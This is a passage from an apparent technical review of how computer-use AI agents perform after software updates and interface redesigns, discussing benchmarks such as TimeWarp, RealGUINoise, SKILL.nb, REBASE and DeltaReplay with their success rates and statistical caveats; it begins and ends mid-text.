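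That small difference isn't a good estimate of the harm from using a manual for the wrong version either, because the programs differ in other ways. With Grok-4.6, the agent had already completed 24 of the 28 ChimeraX tasks before revision, which left little room to improve. Many Lean 4 tasks needed mathematical theorems that the manual doesn't cover, and many TeXstudio tasks needed information from another program. The small gains there don't show that a manual that is too new does less harm than one that is too old.

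Another test gives some evidence that different programs needed different repairs. When ScienceCUA could rewrite existing entries but not add new ones, the Celestia score didn't change with either model, and KAlgebra lost at most one task. GRASS GIS lost five tasks with Grok-4.6 and two with GPT-5.5. So rewriting was nearly enough for the programs with older manuals. But an incomplete procedure can also need rewriting, and ScienceCUA puts incomplete and version-dependent instructions in the same category when diagnosing failures. Li and colleagues could learn more from their existing records by counting the two separately.

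Measuring the cost of mismatch would take two libraries for the same program, built in the same way from two editions of its manual. One edition would match the installed software and the other would be older. The agent would attempt the same tasks with each library and with none, as in the three-arm test, which gives the staleness cost before any revision. Revising both libraries on the same practice tasks would then show how much of the gain comes from repairing the mismatch:

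$$\text{mismatch repaired} = (\text{gain of the older library}) - (\text{gain of the matching library})$$

Suppose revision raises the older library's score from 50% to 65% and the matching library's from 58% to 67%. The loss from staleness then falls from 8 points to 2. The older library gains 15 points and the matching one 9, so the 6-point difference comes from repairing the mismatch.

GRASS GIS would suit this test because its manual is labeled with the release number. For KAlgebra, which seems to have no matching manual, researchers could correct the sentence about z and leave the rest unchanged. The difference in scores would show how much the uncorrected sentence lowered performance.

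Either test would need more tasks than Li and colleagues had for any one program. With one run per task, McNemar's exact test can reach significance at the 5% level only if at least six tasks change result, all in the same direction. For KAlgebra, which had 31 test tasks, the published examples include only three that the corrected skill turned from failure to success.

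## The same tasks on different versions of an interface

The three-arm test keeps the software version fixed and changes the instructions. Other experiments keep the task fixed, give the agent no manual and change the interface, so a lower success rate has to come from the interface change.

### Three websites in six designs

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses three purpose-built websites, each in six versions: an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million Amazon products. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive periods of web design from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a minimal layout from no particular period. The articles and products stay the same in every version. A typical goal is to find out how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150. There are 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks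 across the six versions.

Besides appearance, the designs differ in the positions of elements, the paths to them and the number of steps required. In version 1 of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In version 5 of the news site, the agent has to click a search icon before it can type a query. The older shops put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs. Ishmam and Marino describe no changed default settings or renumbered values, so the experiment provides little evidence about silent failures.

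The steps between versions are also much bigger than ordinary updates. Version 4 of the encyclopedia represents Wikipedia's design from 2005 to 2022. The shop changes from looking like Amazon in version 4 to looking like Temu, a different company's site, in version 5. Ishmam and Marino rebuilt the designs from archived pages with the help of coding agents, and they don't claim the copies are exact. *A Decade in a Day* used the same tasks on four real releases of each of six applications, but its agents worked through a programmatic interface, so a moved button could not affect them. The next section covers a test with real GitLab releases.

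People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so none of the designs made the tasks infeasible. The rates are identical partly because participants did not try every task on every version. They first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, and then tried all six versions only for the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones.

### Reading the page as text or as an image

Ishmam and Marino tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, running each task three times. They set aside 128 goals for training and used the other 103 for testing. One model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, could take either text or images, which allows a direct comparison. As text, it received the page's HTML code or its accessibility tree. As an image, it received a screenshot with a numbered box around each element, known as a set of marks. These are its success rates in percent:

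| Input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

A range of 7 or 8 points is weak evidence that the version mattered, because with three runs of 103 goals, six scores near 23% could be expected to spread over as much as 6 points by chance. The 18.8-point range for marked screenshots is far larger. With images, the model did nearly as well as with text on versions 4 and 6, but it mostly failed on the three oldest designs. Several models, especially those that took images, could not find the search box at the bottom of the old encyclopedia page and kept clicking on things that weren't controls.

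Ishmam and Marino suggest that text input is more robust because the pages' appearance changed more over the years than their code. The results for the two Qwen models that take images fit this explanation. Gemma-3 12B is an exception, since its range is nearly the same for marked screenshots (7.4 points) and HTML (7.2). The tasks also favor text, since visual information is needed or helpful for only about a quarter of the goals.

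With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 0.6% of the tasks. The agents in this experiment act by naming an element's ID number, which a plain screenshot doesn't show, so the low score may reflect the missing IDs more than the model's ability to interpret the screen. Agents that click on screen coordinates, like those in Artificial Analysis's office tasks, don't need these IDs.

A low average also makes an agent look inconsistent. Qwen-3 4B, a text model, had a "flip rate" of 75.3%, meaning that it solved about three quarters of the goals on at least one version and failed them on at least one other. Ishmam and Marino treat such flips as failures caused by the version. But an agent with a 20% chance of success at every goal, whatever the design, would flip on

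$$1 - 0.8^6 - 0.2^6 \approx 0.74$$

of the goals with one run per version. The model's average success rate was 20.4%, so its flip rate could be almost entirely chance.

### Training on an old version

Ishmam and Marino also trained three text models on example runs from a single version. A model that learned from version 1 and then has to work on version 5 is much like one that learned from old tutorials, except that here the age of the training material is known. Their results therefore contain a small three-arm test, with training in place of a manual. These are the success rates on version 5:

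| | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.8% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| Trained on version 5 (current) | 20.1% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| Trained on version 1 (outdated) | 9.7% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Staleness cost | 10.4 points | 8.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Net harm | 9.1 points | 15.2 points | −6.3 points |

Training on outdated examples instead of current ones lowers all three models' scores by a similar amount, but the models differ in how they compare with having no training at all. Llama could do almost nothing on these sites before training, so even outdated examples helped it. Qwen-3 4B did better with no training than with examples from version 1. The Thinking model, which reasons at length before it acts, lost 6.5 points even with current examples, so the age of the data accounts for only 8.7 of the 15.2 points it lost with outdated ones.

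Training on a newer version of an interface can also lower a model's score on an older one. Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on version 1 after training on that version, but 13.6% after training on version 5. Llama's score was 4.5 points lower in the same comparison, and the Thinking model's score did not drop.

Ishmam and Marino conclude that failure often grows with the distance between the training version and the test version. These are the scores of the models trained on version 1:

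| Model | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 14.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.1 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |

The results for Qwen-3 4B fit this conclusion well. Its score falls at every step from version 1 to version 5. After training on version 1, it scored 1.0 and 0.7 points higher than the untrained model on the first two versions, but 2.9, 5.5, 9.1 and 10.1 points lower on the other four.

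The other two models don't show a steady decline. Llama did almost as well on version 4 as on version 1, and the Thinking model's scores barely changed apart from a dip on version 5. Training on version 5 doesn't produce a steady decline toward older versions either. With that training, Qwen-3 4B did better on version 2 than on version 4, and Llama did slightly worse on version 5 than on three of the older versions. A steady decline in one of six cases is suggestive, but it isn't enough evidence to predict an agent's drop in performance from the age of its training data.

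Version numbers are a poor measure of how much two versions of an interface differ. On the news site, a page has on average about 33 links, buttons and other controls in version 1, 48 in version 2 and 41 in version 4. By this count, version 4 is closer to version 1 than version 2 is.

A theorem in *TimeWarp* expresses the idea without version numbers. Let $L_v(\theta)$ be the error of model $\theta$ in imitating a teacher on version $v$, and let $d(u,v)$ be the largest difference in error between versions $u$ and $v$ for any model under consideration. Then for a new version $u$,

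$$L_u(\theta) \le \min_{v}\,\bigl[L_v(\theta) + d(u,v)\bigr]$$

where $v$ ranges over the training versions. The error on a redesigned site is thus at most the error on some earlier design plus the distance to it. This permits failure to grow with distance but doesn't require it. As Ishmam and Marino note, nobody can estimate $d$ without data from the new version, so a developer can't use the formula to find out before a release how much damage it will do.

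### Plans that work on every version

A recording of someone's clicks is useful as training data only while the page stays the same. Ishmam and Marino's remedy is to record a plan instead and let a stronger agent turn it into clicks on each version:

1. AI models receive a goal and its correct answer and draft a plan. For a question about whether two encyclopedia articles mention biophysics, the plan starts by typing "Biology" in the search box and pressing Enter.
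2. A person checks the plan on one version of the site and adds checkpoints. The plan must not contain anything that is true of only one version, such as the position of the search box.
3. A teacher agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, follows the plan on all six versions. At each step it records its reasoning, its current plan, notes to itself and its action.
4. An automatic judge discards the runs that end with a wrong answer.
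5. The student, a smaller model, learns to reproduce everything the teacher wrote.

The last step differs from ordinary imitation, which trains the student only on the teacher's actions. If $h$ is what the agent has seen and done so far and $y$ is the teacher's full response, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)]$$

where ordinary imitation would have the action alone in place of $y$.

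The teacher succeeded in 757 of 768 training runs (98.6%). This rate doesn't measure how well GPT-5 handles old designs, because the plans were written with knowledge of the answers. The example plan ends with an instruction to report "Biology". In a small trial without human corrections to the plans, the teacher succeeded 60–70% of the time.

Plans also take less human work. On 20 goals, annotators needed 27 seconds per goal to correct a plan and 1 minute 57 seconds to record the clicks, with an average of 1.3 retries per task. When a site is redesigned, the teacher can rerun the old plan, but annotators have to record the clicks again. A plan can still become outdated, for instance if the new site has no search.

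The next table gives average success rates over all six versions and shows which parts of the method made a difference:

| Training data | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Actions, version 6 only | 19.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Actions, all versions | 18.5% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| Actions and reasoning, all versions | 27.4% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
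| Full responses, all versions | 37.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

Training on examples from all six versions helped little when the student saw only the actions. Training on full responses from a single version was not enough either. After training on those from version 1, Qwen-3 4B averaged about 16%, less than with no training. The large gains came from training on full responses from all six versions. Even then, the Thinking model finished slightly below its starting point, perhaps because the teacher's way of reasoning didn't suit it.

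As average scores improved, the range across versions widened from 4.5 to 5.8 points for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.6 to 6.8 for Llama, but narrowed from 6.8 to 2.0 for the Thinking model. However, Qwen-3 4B's flip rate fell to 63.8%. An agent with a 38% chance of success on every attempt would flip on about 94% of goals, so the trained model was fairly consistent about which goals it could do.

In a harder test, Ishmam and Marino trained the student models on versions 1 to 5 and tested them on version 6, a design the models had never seen. Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7%, compared with 12.9% after training on version 1 alone and 17.8% after training on version 5 alone. Llama scored 26.2%, compared with 11.7% and 16.5%. The Thinking model scored 27.9%, again no better than the 29.5% it scored without training.

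Some of this gain may come from the number of example runs rather than their variety, because five versions supply about five times as many runs as one. Ishmam and Marino found that Qwen-3 4B improved roughly in proportion to the number of examples when it learned from full responses. When they added version 6 to the training data, the model gained 8.8 points on version 6 and an average of 6.3 points on the five versions already in the data. Training on the same number of runs from one version and from five would separate the two effects.

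Retraining on each new release in turn is riskier. Qwen-3 4B and Llama did worse on version 6 after further training on version 1, which Ishmam and Marino attribute to forgetting. A developer whose customers run several releases would probably need to keep training examples from every release.

None of these results shows how well an agent would follow a version-independent plan, because the students never saw the plans during the test.

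### Differences without an update

Two people using the same release can see quite different screens. *OpenApps* (2025) provides six simple applications, such as a calendar and a messenger, whose appearance and content researchers can change separately. Agents were fairly consistent within one configuration but varied drastically between configurations. Faults such as repeating the same actions in a loop also varied drastically between configurations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, points out that these applications lack the depth of real products and that nobody separately validated the tasks.

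*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) changed only the content of ten phone applications, filling them with posts, songs and messages to suit ten invented users. Six open models attempted the same types of task for each user. Average success ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another, a gap of 9.3 points. For agents that read text, the gap between *TimeWarp*'s designs was about as large. The models completed roughly half of the tasks on average, but only 17–26% of the task types for all ten users.

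Many of the failures began when the agent chose the wrong item. An agent looking for a particular post would open one with a similar title instead of scrolling further, even when the request gave the exact title. If an update moves "Export" out of view, an agent might similarly choose "Export settings" because it is already on the screen.

Variety in training helped, as it did in *TimeWarp*. Park and colleagues trained a model by comparing its results for different users, and its success rate with new users rose from 55.1% to 64.5%. Ten rounds of training on eight users gave a result 9.7 points better than ten rounds on one user.

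These studies complicate any test of a real update. If the old version has one user's files on it and the new version has another's, a difference in success could come from the files. The test should use the same content on both versions, and preferably be repeated with several sets of content.

### Interfaces with disturbances

In version 5 of the *TimeWarp* shop, an agent got stuck on a pop-up advertisement. Pop-ups can appear on any version, and two other benchmarks test this kind of disturbance.

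*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and desktop applications. In 200 of them, a click has no effect, a login page or CAPTCHA appears, an advertisement or cookie notice covers the page, the page loads slowly, or the network fails. UI-TARS, a small model built for GUI tasks, completed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of those with one of these problems. CogAgent, a similar model, completed 14.4% and 2.1%. The general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, completed almost none of either kind.

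The normal and disturbed conditions used different tasks, however, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbances. The benchmark also consists of fixed screenshots, and an agent fails if any action departs from the one recorded path, so closing an advertisement in another way would count as a failure.

UI-TARS located elements almost as accurately in the disturbed tasks (61.8%) as in the normal ones (62.3%), but it chose the right action less often (28.9% compared with 35.4%). In one task on the website 58.com, a login page appeared unexpectedly. The agent should have asked a person for help, but it clicked the link to 58.com again, which would have kept returning it to the same page. Yang and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to deleted files or passwords typed into the wrong page, though they did not measure how often agents act unsafely.

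*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did measure this. It added 42 kinds of disturbance to copies of real websites and open-source Android applications, so that agents could attempt each of 207 tasks with and without a disturbance. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. Both developers have since released better models, but the two tested here are far more capable than those in *TimeWarp*.

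Each agent had three attempts at each task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. All seven did worse with disturbances, losing 13.8–78.6% of their original scores. Some of the differences between agents are much smaller in percentage points. WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, a relative loss of 42.9% but a drop of 13.4 points. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 16.6% but a drop of 14.2 points. The largest relative loss was AppAgent's, measured on only 35 phone tasks, of which it passed 14 without disturbances and 3 with them.

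Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also understates the drop in reliability for someone who runs the task once. If an agent's chance of success in a single run fell from 80% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in three independent runs would fall only from 99% to 88%.

The disturbances fall into four groups. Those that affected timing, such as delays and incoming calls, reduced scores by 35.3% relative to the undisturbed tasks. Misleading or contradictory content reduced them by 26.7%, controls that responded in unexpected ways by 23.1%, and changes in appearance by 16.0%. Blurred or gray pages had almost no effect. If updates follow the same order, a new color scheme should matter less than a button whose label no longer fits what it does. But most of the disturbances, such as fake search bars, are changes no developer would introduce as an improvement, so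 the percentages themselves don't carry over to updates.

Every agent behaved unsafely more often with disturbances than without them. The share of unsafe runs rose from 1.4% to 21.4% for Claude Computer Use. For the two phone agents, it rose from zero to 20.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and 45.7% for AppAgent. Wu and colleagues listed the actions and consequences that would be unsafe in each task, and GPT-5.5 judged the recorded runs against those lists. In a pilot study, its safety judgments agreed with people's in 97% of cases.

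Some of that rise may come from the disturbances themselves, because a deceptive link lets the agent make a mistake that wasn't possible on the original page. An ordinary update would usually add fewer opportunities for error, but it could still put "Delete" where "Archive" used to be. An agent that clicked the old position would then delete the item, and if only failed tasks are counted, this looks the same as a harmless mistake.

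## Stored procedures after real updates

An agent that saves a procedure on one release and reuses it on the next creates its own outdated instructions. Two studies measured how this reuse affects performance after real updates, one on GitLab and the other on nine phone apps. In both, agents that reused old procedures without checking them did worse than agents that started with nothing stored.

### GitLab tasks with memory from an older release

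*SKILL.nb* uses 180 GitLab tasks, such as submitting a code change for review, to compare three ways of storing an agent's experience. Agent Workflow Memory condenses earlier runs into written workflows, and ReasoningBank condenses them into reasoning strategies. Both add the relevant entries to the AI model's prompt as advice. The third method, SKILL.nb, stores notebooks that contain code as well as text, and the agent checks each step as it runs. All three methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which is no longer among the strongest models.

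With each method, an agent first built up a memory by working through the tasks on GitLab 15.7. The researchers then froze that memory and reused it for the same tasks on GitLab 16.11 and 18.9. They restored the frozen memory before every task so that the agent couldn't carry over what it learned on the new release. They upgraded GitLab with its own upgrade procedure, which kept the projects and other data the same.

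For comparison, each method also started with an empty memory on each new release. These are the numbers of tasks completed out of 180:

| Method | 16.11, empty start | 16.11, old memory | 18.9, empty start | 18.9, old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 87 | 61 | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 93 | 74 | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 111 | 108 | 110 | 111 |

When they started with empty memory, all three methods did better on the newer releases than on 15.7. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 45.6% on 15.7 to 50.0% on 18.9. The researchers suggest that the newer pages are easier for browser automation to handle and that the model's training may have covered them better. The losses on 18.9 (26 tasks for Agent Workflow Memory and 20 for ReasoningBank) therefore came from the old memory, not from a harder interface.

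The losses on 16.11 were almost the same, at 26 and 19 tasks. Between 15.7 and 16.11, GitLab introduced new navigation, a new default editor for working on several files and a redesigned project page. The later changes up to 18.9 caused almost no further losses. As with the redesigned websites in *TimeWarp*, the gap between version numbers poorly predicted the size of the loss.

These losses should fall somewhere between the two differences in the three-arm test, the net harm and the staleness cost. An agent that starts with an empty memory saves new experience as it goes, so by the last task it has a memory of the running version.

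The researchers also didn't reuse the frozen memory on GitLab 15.7, so some of the loss could come from reusing any memory, even a current one. Another of their experiments suggests that this share of the loss is small. The three methods repeated 812 tasks on unchanged websites, with reworded requests and the memory from the first round. Agent Workflow Memory's success rate fell by 2.6 points in the second round and ReasoningBank's by 0.4, compared with 14.4 and 11.1 points on GitLab 18.9. The memories kept changing in later rounds, though, and by the fifth round the declines had reached 7.0 and 4.6 points.

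The unpaired margin of error is about 10 points, as in the earlier example with 180 tasks. ReasoningBank's loss is only slightly larger than that. SKILL.nb gained one task, but given the same margin, its true change could still be a loss of several points.

SKILL.nb also completed no more tasks with its old memory than with an empty one, even though the memory came from the same 180 tasks. The old procedures did no measurable harm, but the test doesn't show that they helped. They may have saved time or computing costs, but neither was reported for this test.

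The researchers found in the logs that old memories often contained details of the old pages, such as identifiers for elements to click. This fits the results, but *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) warns that an error that matches an old procedure doesn't prove that the memory caused it. The agent might have made the same error without the memory, so the comparison with starting with an empty memory is better evidence.

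### One step on three releases

The step of opening a project's commit history in GitLab shows how SKILL.nb can cope with an update. In GitLab 15.7, a user opens this list of saved code changes by clicking a link such as "48 Commits" in the project summary. GitLab 16.11 has a "History" button for this, and in 18.9 the button is in a different place.

SKILL.nb stores a step as

$$s = \langle I, P, C, \Gamma, M \rangle$$

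where $I$ is the intent, $P$ the written procedure, $C$ the optional code, $\Gamma$ a pair of gates and $M$ metadata for finding the step again. For the commit history, a notebook made on 15.7 might contain the following:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | Open the project's commit history |
| Procedure | Click the number of commits in the project summary |
| Code | Find the link by its class name and click it |
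| Gate before the step | The user is signed in and the right project is open |
| Gate after the step | The page shows the project's commits |

Suppose that the code no longer finds its link on 18.9. The step could then run like this:

1. The first gate passes, because the right project is open.
2. The code fails to open the commit history, so the second gate fails.
3. The agent tries the written procedure and looks for a number of commits to click. If the summary no longer shows one, this fails too.
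4. The agent now has only the intent. It sees the "History" button, clicks it, and the second gate passes.

The parts are ordered from most to least likely to go out of date. Later parts also tend to take more work from the model, since running stored code takes less work than finding a new route.

If the first gate fails, the agent looks for the cause and tries to repair the problem before starting the step. If at least a quarter of the steps in a workflow have caused trouble, the agent replans the rest of the task.

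A gate is a short program that checks things such as the page's address, its text or the values in a form. One published example, for the GitLab page where users propose a code change, looks for the words "New merge request", "Source branch" and "Target branch". Gates can also become outdated. If GitLab renamed "Source branch" to "From", the agent could reach the right page and still fail the check.

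A gate can also be too lenient. Like a test script, it will miss a changed default value unless it includes a read-back.

Falling back to another method is also risky when a step can't safely run twice. If the code submits a merge request but the second gate mistakenly fails, another attempt could submit a duplicate. SKILL.nb accounts for this problem when validating stored procedures and avoids simply rerunning such a submission.

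### When a step becomes code

SKILL.nb doesn't turn every successful step into code. It makes four kinds of decision from its records:

- It releases a workflow for reuse once it has seen enough similar runs.
- It adds code to a step once enough validated runs support that step.
- It returns a step to written instructions after a certain number of accepted repairs.
- It retires a workflow when repairs have become costly across its steps.

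Crossing a threshold starts a review, and the change takes effect only if it passes validation. One strict setting in the experiments required eight similar runs to release a workflow and five supporting runs to add code, and withdrew the code after two repairs. A loose setting required four runs for a workflow and three for code, and allowed five repairs.

For retirement, SKILL.nb calculates the average repair burden of a workflow's $n$ steps:

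$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(1,\ \frac{c_i}{c_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens (units of text the model reads or writes) used for repairs to step $i$, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the number used in the largest single repair in earlier logs. Because of the cap, one troublesome step in a ten-step workflow can add at most 0.1. The strict setting retires a workflow at 0.25 and the loose one at 0.50, so that step would lose its code but the workflow would stay in use.

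The full system uses logs to set thresholds separately for each group of similar steps and workflows. It chooses the cheapest threshold that keeps an upper confidence limit on the rate of bad decisions at or below 5%. By the published formula, a group needs at least 52 logged decisions to meet this condition, even if none was bad. Smaller groups go to a separate review, so automatic thresholds suit an office that often runs similar procedures better than one with many rare procedures.

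To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on 258 difficult web tasks. A regression here is a task that worked before a change to the stored procedures and failed after it. The token counts cover only the upkeep of the procedures:

| Version of SKILL.nb | Tasks completed | Regressions | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.4% | 3.3% | 36,000 |
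| Text only | 33.3% | 8.8% | 57,000 |
| Code only, no fallback | 31.0% | 14.7% | 42,000 |
| No gates | 32.6% | 18.6% | 45,000 |
| No return to text and no retirement | 34.1% | 12.4% | 47,000 |

The differences in completed tasks are 4 to 7 points, within the margin of error of about 8 points for two separate runs. The differences in regressions are clearer, and removing the gates increased them the most. Turning steps into code too readily also lowered success, from 32.0% to 27.1% over three rounds with the loose setting. Success stayed near 31% with the strict setting and reached 38.3% with thresholds set from the logs.

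None of these runs involved a new version of the software, so they don't show which part of SKILL.nb protected it on the newer GitLab releases. The rules for withdrawing code or retiring workflows can't have done so, because the researchers discarded all lasting changes after each task. The gates and the fallback are the most likely explanation, which could be checked by running the 18.9 test without them.

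### Recorded paths on updated phone apps

*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result for phone apps with a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in an agent that runs on the device itself. The agent's experience consists of recorded paths, in which each step is an action and a short description of its target element's role, label and position.

The test covered nine Android apps with five tasks each. After each app's update, every method made five attempts at each task, and Wu and colleagues repeated the whole experiment three times. It includes all three arms of the test for outdated instructions, with recorded paths in place of a manual:

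| Experience | Success on the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| Recorded on the new version | About 93% |
| Recorded on the old version | 37.6% |

Compared with no experience, current experience improved performance by 45.6 points and old experience reduced it by a net 10.1, a difference of about 56 points. Most of that difference is the lost benefit of current experience, but old experience was also worse than none in all nine apps, which would be unlikely by chance.

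For each app, Wu and colleagues used the next release that changed something along a recorded path and skipped any that didn't, so these updates were not typical. If only one release in ten affects a path, the average loss per release would be about a tenth as large as the loss they measured.

In apps where elements had moved, old experience reduced success by an average of 8.4 points compared with no experience. The loss was 12.7 points where the update had added a dialog or a permission request. Apps with renamed labels, or with added or removed steps, fell in between. Nine apps across four types of change are too few to rank the types.

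In 62.2% of executions, the agent still found an element to act on at a step that the update had broken. It continued and noticed the problem only three steps later. Its replay method probably contributes to this delay, because it looks up the recorded element instead of working out from the screen what to do. An agent that interprets every new screen might notice sooner.

### Repair from differences between accessibility trees

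To repair a broken step, a model has to find out what replaced the old element. Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence that a phone could send to a stronger model in the cloud, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only the description of the old element, the model repaired 27.4% of the broken steps. With a list of differences between the old and new accessibility trees around that element, it repaired 79.1%. A screenshot added another 9.4 percentage points but typically took about 37 times as much data.

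For the commit-history step, such a list might show that the link "48 Commits" has disappeared and that a new button called "History" is now nearby. A screenshot also shows the button, but the model has to identify which elements are new. Where an interface has no accessibility tree, REBASE sends an image instead.

REBASE uses this evidence at two points. When a new release appears, the cloud system replays the stored paths on a virtual phone, stops where one fails and prepares a corrected step. The user's phone also checks every recorded step before and after carrying it out. If a check fails and no correction exists yet, the phone first sends the cloud system as little evidence as possible, adding more only if the repair fails. The cloud system tests each correction before returning it, then saves it for other phones with the same version.

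With these repairs, the agent succeeded in 93.8% of attempts, about the same as with experience recorded on the new version. When Wu and colleagues removed the phone's own checks, the success rate fell only to 90.4%, but the agent carried out an average of 3.7 outdated steps per attempt instead of 0.1.

The checks can't prevent every wrong action. If an outdated step still matches an element, the phone detects the error only from the next screen, after the step has run once. That does little harm if the step opens the wrong menu, but it is too late if the step sends a message.

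Success fell to 80.4% when the cloud model sent repairs as written advice instead of exact actions. SKILL.nb does fall back from code to text, but it uses a far stronger model, which is better able to interpret a general instruction.

Repairs can also start before any step fails. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes SkillGuard, which extracts a skill's assumptions about its environment, tests whether they still hold, and uses the failed ones to locate what needs repair. This requires distinguishing the assumptions the skill depends on from details that merely appear in it.

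Developers of code libraries publish the exact changes in each release, and *Repo2Skill-Evo* tests whether agents can use those changes to update stored skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that even with this information, the best of six agents scored only 69.7% on a measure that balances missed updates against wrong ones. Agents that work through an interface seldom get such a complete list of changes.

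### Reusing only the steps that still apply

An agent can also leave an old procedure unrepaired and use only the parts that still fit. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaReplay*, developed a method that chooses among three options at each step. Suppose the agent once recorded a lunch expense of $20 and now has to enter a taxi fare of $35:

- Opening the app and the expense form works as before, so the agent replays those steps.
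- The step that typed "20" is still the right kind of step, so the agent repeats it with "35".
- If the new task needs a step that the record doesn't contain, the agent ignores the record and works from the screen.

DeltaReplay first compares the current screen with the recorded one. If they match, it looks for the element that plays the same role as the recorded one, even if its number in the element list has changed. It finds the values to replace by comparing the two task descriptions word by word. If the screen doesn't match the expected position in the record, the model checks whether any recorded step applies.

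Bai and colleagues tested this on 116 Android tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. They grouped the tasks by the closest record in memory:

| Closest record | Tasks | Success without memory | Success with DeltaReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 20 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| The same type of task with other values | 22 | 63.6% | 86.4% |
| Another task in the same app | 48 | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Nothing from the app | 26 | 30.8% | 34.6% |
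| All tasks | 116 | 49.1% | 56.9% |

In the fourth group, DeltaReplay had nothing to reuse but still completed one more task than the agent without memory, so a difference of one task can be noise. The gain in the third group is also one task, so the real improvement is in the first two. Of the 42 tasks in those two groups, DeltaReplay alone solved eight and the agent without memory alone solved one.

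The tests with some safeguards removed are more relevant to outdated instructions. On the 22 tasks with other values, replaying the record exactly succeeded 9.1% of the time. When the agent had to use the best match in memory and could neither compare screens nor ignore the record, it completed 45.5% of the tasks, still fewer than with no memory. A mostly correct procedure can therefore be worse than none if the agent has to follow all of it.

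The app versions stayed the same in these tests. A new value is easier to handle than an update because the task description includes the value but wouldn't mention a changed menu. If DeltaReplay can't find an element because an update moved or removed it, the agent sensibly works from the screen. But the screen comparison accepts rough matches, so a form with one new default value would probably pass, and the agent would replay the old step.

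### Old memory that helped software testing

Memory from earlier versions can also be useful. In *Beyond Static GUI Agent*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed MemoDroid, which adds memory to AI tools that explore apps to find bugs. They tried it with five such tools on five successive versions of Wallet, a finance app. MemoDroid started with no memory and accumulated experience from each version before testing the next.

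The main measure was activity coverage, the share of the app's activities that a tool reached. An activity is roughly one screen of an Android app. These are the averages over the five tools:

| | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 28% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| With memory from earlier versions | 28% | 39% | 46% | 49% | 52% |

Each tool also found one or two more bugs with memory than without it. Coverage kept rising after the upgrade from version 2.4 to 4.0, which Chen and colleagues describe as major.

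This differs from the results for GitLab and the phone apps mainly because the testing tools had no set task to complete. A tool that follows an outdated path to an unexpected screen may have increased its coverage, but an agent that has to record a payment fails if it ends up there. A wrong turn also uses up only a little of a testing tool's hour with the app. The bugs it looks for, such as crashes, are often obvious when they happen, whereas a wrong setting in a completed task may not be obvious.

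MemoDroid's memory also differed in that it stores not only records of earlier actions but also summaries of which functions to explore, which actions had no effect and which caused crashes. For example, advice to test the form for adding a transaction stays useful when the form moves to another menu.

The experiment covers only one app, and the amount of memory grew with each version, so it doesn't show how much the memory's age mattered. Memory of the same size from version 5.0 might have helped more. Giving MemoDroid's memory to an agent with set tasks in version 5.0 would show whether the kind of memory or the kind of goal made the difference.

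### What checks and repairs cost

The simplest response to an update is to delete the old memory, which would have avoided the losses in the GitLab and phone tests. But Chrome updates every two weeks, so an agent would have to discard all its stored procedures for Chrome that often, even if most of the steps still worked.

Wu and colleagues measured what several alternatives cost. The cloud calls and energy in this table are averages per attempt:

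| Method | Success | Calls to the cloud model | Energy used by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old experience without repair | 37.6% | 0 | 940 J |
| No experience | 47.7% | 0 | 1,730 J |
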